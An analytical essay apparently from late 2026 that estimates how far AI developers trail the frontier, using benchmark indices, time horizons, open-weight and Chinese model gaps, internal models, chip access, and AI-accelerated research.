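Developers release models every few weeks or months, so their public progress comes in steps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the length of a lag in months therefore depends on how one defines the lag.

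Suppose the leader releases a model that scores 100 in January and one that scores 110 in July, and a follower reaches 106 in September. The follower has passed the January model but hasn't reached the July one, so measuring its lag from January (eight months) gives too long a lag, and measuring from July (two months) gives too short a one. scaling01 prefers a third method, which draws a straight line between the leader's two scores. That line passes 106 in late April, so the lag is about four and a half months.

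### The leading American companies

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of several tests into an Intelligence Index. In January 2026 OpenAI's best model scored 50, Anthropic's 49 and Google's 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*.

Anthropic then moved ahead. Its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 topped the index when they came out in June, as *Behold Mythos!* reported. In early September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put OpenAI's new model five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced many of the tests, so later scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. Anthropic still came first on the new version, but by only one point, 58 to OpenAI's 57.

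Google was well behind at that point, with 50 points for Gemini 4 Argon. Within two weeks it had Gemini 4 Carbon, which scores 60. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first as of 17 November, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and then Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than the model OpenAI released in early September, which puts its score at 62 and OpenAI's pace at about 2 points a month. At that pace, Google's 2-point gap to OpenAI is about a month of progress.

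Anthropic was first on all four of these dates between June and November, so it may have a modest capability advantage. But it also released several leading models in that time, and a company that releases often is more likely to be in front on any given day. The order is different on some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 at building interactive 3D scenes, and in September Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was about level with GPT-6 Astra at coding.

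METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a different measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models reach up to 27 hours and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. If one developer is at 27 hours, a second developer three months behind should be at

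$$27 \times 2^{-3/3.6} \approx 15 \text{ hours}$$

So a lag of three months can look like a large margin when people compare hours.

The horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that errors in the estimates of human working time could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error would probably shift every developer's figure in the same direction, so it affects the absolute numbers more than the gaps between developers.

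### Chinese and open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that training produced, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. The index combines many tests into one scale, on which 8 points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 the gap was three months and 7 points.

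Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that time has been American. The best open-weight models now come from China and are about 4 months behind, so the current Chinese lag is probably near the bottom of that range.

Public tests may make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. When Artificial Analysis changed its index in October, open-weight models went from trailing by 3 points to trailing by 12. About 60% of the new index relies on private questions or answers. The old index understated the gap, perhaps because some developers had tuned their models to the public tests or because the old tests had become too easy to separate the best models.

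On other work, the gap has nearly vanished. In Artificial Analysis' ranking for office tasks such as writing reports, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an Elo rating of 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder 1857, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 1856. By the Elo formula, evaluators should prefer Opus's work to Kimi's about 51% of the time, and the margins of error are more than twice their 10-point gap. Kimi came out only a month after Opus. But Artificial Analysis dropped this test from its main index in October.

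| Models compared | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Google's best, November 2026 | 2 (Artificial Analysis) | About 1, at OpenAI's recent pace |
| Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 12 (Artificial Analysis) | About 6, at the same pace |
| Best closed and best open-weight, since January 2026 | 8 (Epoch AI) | 4 |
| Best American and best Chinese, since 2023 | No average given | 7, ranging from 4 to 14 |

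DeepNash stayed ahead in Stratego for about three years. Nothing in this table comes close to that.

### The Remote Labor Index

The clearest exception is on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as design or data work, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026, lists scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

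The rival model in this comparison was already two months old, and OpenAI had replaced it by 17 November. Anthropic gives no score for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's own best score also doubled in about two months, so a rival two months behind would appear half as good.

A doubling on this index may not require a large improvement in the model. Suppose a project has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 92.5% of the time finishes about 21% of projects, and one that gets each step right 95.7% of the time finishes about 41%. Real projects are messier, but any test that requires a whole project to succeed will exaggerate small differences in reliability. The larger gap is still the one that matters to customers, because they need finished projects.

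Anthropic's page covers 14 tests, and picking the one with the most striking gap is again selecting on the outcome. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by only 69.9% to 65.5% on a test of long programming tasks, and it loses to Gemini 4 Carbon, 51.4% to 53.9%, on a test of business workflows. It more than doubles GPT-6 Astra's score on a robotics simulation that Anthropic ran itself, but GPT-6.2 Astra beat it 79 to 75 on Artificial Analysis' robotics test.

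Such a lead can end quickly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the 14 tests, which consists of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reported 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. The two organisations may have run the test differently, but it would be unwise to assume that the freelance gap is still 20 points.

### Mythos and cybersecurity

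Anthropic's Mythos models are the versions of its most capable systems that it offers to vetted users, with fewer restrictions on work such as finding security flaws. The first, Mythos Preview, was an unusually large advance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* is named for the size of the jump on Epoch AI's index. A rival that was level with Anthropic before the jump and kept to the usual pace would have fallen about six months behind.

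The same analysis gives reasons for caution. Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of larger models, so Anthropic may simply have used more computing power than the trend would predict. A rich rival can do the same. Anthropic may also have optimised for the tests it used to calculate the score.

On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%. The scores may not be comparable, because each laboratory's score comes from its own set of tasks. If they are, OpenAI needed at most five months to come within one percentage point of Mythos 5.1, which came out after June 2026, since Anthropic published both scores on 9 November.

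By then Anthropic had Mythos 5.2, which scored 76.3%. Even Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without its safeguards. Anthropic therefore seems to have taken a new lead in cybersecurity just as OpenAI closed the previous one, much as DeepMind did in protein prediction between 2018 and 2020. How long the new lead lasts will be better evidence of Anthropic's capability than how large the lead is.

### What public releases leave out

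All these figures compare models that outsiders can test, but a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Suppose one company finishes a model in March, another finishes an equally good one in June, and both release in July. The public sees a tie, though the first company had a three-month lead, during which it could use its model for research.

A METR chart that includes some of Anthropic's unreleased models gives a little evidence of how large this effect is at the company. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) compares two of these models with public models of the same date and finds gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay took each pair to be versions of the same underlying model, so the comparison can't show how far ahead an entirely new internal model would be.

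A hidden lead also requires rivals' internal models to be less far ahead of their public ones. If every developer is three months ahead of its own public models, the gaps between developers are the same as they appear. METR had unprecedented access to Anthropic's internal data, but outsiders can't compare developers' unreleased progress without similar data from the others.

### Fewer companies at the front

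Some rivals could drop out if training becomes too expensive. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out in 2023. In the waiting-time model, a leader with one serious rival instead of five would have an expected lead five times as long.

Building a model close to the frontier costs much less than building the leading one. CNBC, quoted by Willison, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking cost $4.6 million to train, according to a source, but couldn't verify the figure. Such figures usually leave out staff and failed experiments. But if even ten times that amount buys a model a few months behind the frontier, a market can have many followers and very few companies that could take the lead.

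Revenue could widen the difference, because a company that sells more can buy more computing. Todd found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two companies started a year with equal revenue and grew at those rates, one would earn about three times as much as the other by the end. Todd left open whether Anthropic could keep growing that fast once it earned most of the frontier companies' revenue.

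### Access to chips

Chinese developers have plenty of money and engineers but fewer good chips than their American rivals. Suppose they had a tenth as much computing. If the computing used for training kept doubling every six months, as it did between 2012 and 2020, the Chinese developers would be about 20 months behind.

Chinese models have usually been much closer than that. Chinese companies may be less short of computing than they appear, since they can also rent it abroad, or followers may make up for much of the shortage by learning from the leaders.

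Chip shortages may matter more if developers come to need large amounts of computing power to run AI agents that do research, as well as to train models. A follower can copy a training method from a paper, but would still need the hardware to run a hundred thousand agents.

### Secrecy and limits on release

Frontier developers publish much less than DeepMind did about Go. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic says in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it did this to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

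Anthropic evidently believes it has knowledge that its rivals lack and could use. It might be wrong, since a company can't easily tell which of its secrets others have already worked out. Secrecy would matter most in the case that worried Yudkowsky, a new approach that others had neglected, because rivals wouldn't know there was anything to copy.

A developer can still use a model whose public release is restricted. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, then suspended access to both and later restored it. Despite the interruption, Anthropic still held first place on the Artificial Analysis index in September.

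A longer restriction, such as one imposed by a government, would reduce the leader's sales, which would help its rivals, but it would also stop them from studying the model. If the leader could still use the model for research, its actual lead would grow even as its lead in publicly available models shrank.

### AI that speeds up its owner's research

A decisive lead would most likely come from a feedback loop in which a better model helps its developer build the next one sooner. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. The data on public models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old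 rate of progress, but the data on unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tests, where answers are easier to check (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). OpenAI's finding is about success at tasks and METR's is about the rate of progress, so we can't use them to tell which company's research is speeding up more.

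To see what a speed-up does to a lead, suppose two developers follow the same path three months apart, and progress doubles in speed once a developer's models reach a certain level. The leader reaches it first. Over the next three months it makes six months' worth of progress at the old rate while the follower makes three, so the margin grows from three months' worth to six. Then the follower reaches the same level and speeds up too, and the margin stops growing. In general, if the lead time is *L* and both are now moving at *s* times the old speed, the margin is

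$$\text{margin} = s \times L$$

If AI progress doubles in speed, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old rate. At ten times the speed, it equals 30 months. The follower still reaches the leader's current position in three months, so the lead becomes decisive only if the leader can do something in that time that its rivals cannot undo.

The lead time itself grows if the follower speeds up less than the leader. If the leader moves at double speed for a year while the follower stays at the old speed, the lead grows by 12 months' worth of progress at the old speed. That could happen if the follower lacks the computing power to run enough agents, or if the leader keeps its best research model to itself.

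AI may not be able to speed up some parts of research. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents more than double each researcher's output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. In the simplest version of such a calculation, coding used to take 57% of a researcher's time and now takes an eighth as long. The same work then takes about half as long as before (7% of the old time for coding plus 43% for everything else), so output doubles. Even instant coding would raise output only to 2.3 times the old level, because the other 43% would remain.

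Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers whether a shortage of computing power for experiments will be a limit of this kind. A doubling has already happened without this limit appearing, which Davidson thinks rules out the strongest versions of the argument, but it could still appear later. Judgment may be another limit. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and none of the designs was good enough. However, Opus 5.5 came close, while every model had been clearly below the standard a year earlier.

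Naam (2026) is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work, Naam estimates that OpenAI's models can do tasks of only about 16 minutes with 80% reliability, and Google's only about 9 minutes. Extrapolations from METR's chart give figures more than 30 times as long. Naam discusses one reply, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two. Its models' public scores don't suggest a gap nearly that large, but Anthropic hasn't released comparable internal data, so outsiders can't check.

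### How rivals catch up

Several things work against all these causes of separation. One is that people change jobs and take what they know with them. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. In 2025 Meta, which had fallen behind, hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and by September 2026 its model matched GPT-6 Astra at coding. Meta also spent an enormous amount on computing, so hiring alone doesn't explain its recovery, but a rich company evidently can rejoin the leading group.

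A developer that keeps its methods secret still shows competitors what is possible when it releases a model. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid the full reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as the full version of o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek published its method and the model's weights, so other developers no longer had to work out the approach for themselves.

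A follower can also use distillation, which means sending a rival's better model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of its own R1 model, to teach reasoning to smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. Distillation usually brings a follower close to the model it copies but not past it, and it doesn't work on a model that the leader hasn't released.

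Shared suppliers also keep developers close. Most of them buy chips from Nvidia, and Google sells computing to Anthropic, so a better chip reaches several competitors at about the same time. A chip shortage could separate them, because a company that reserved chips early would have a supply its rivals couldn't buy at any reasonable price. Epoch AI found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

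Most of these forces take a certain number of months, however fast research is moving. If a researcher takes three months to change employers, the ideas they bring are three months old. When research moves twice as fast, those ideas are as out of date as six-month-old ideas used to be. AI can speed up some kinds of copying too, since an agent that can do research can also work out how a rival achieved a published result. But it can't get a chip factory built sooner or copy a model that nobody outside the company has seen.
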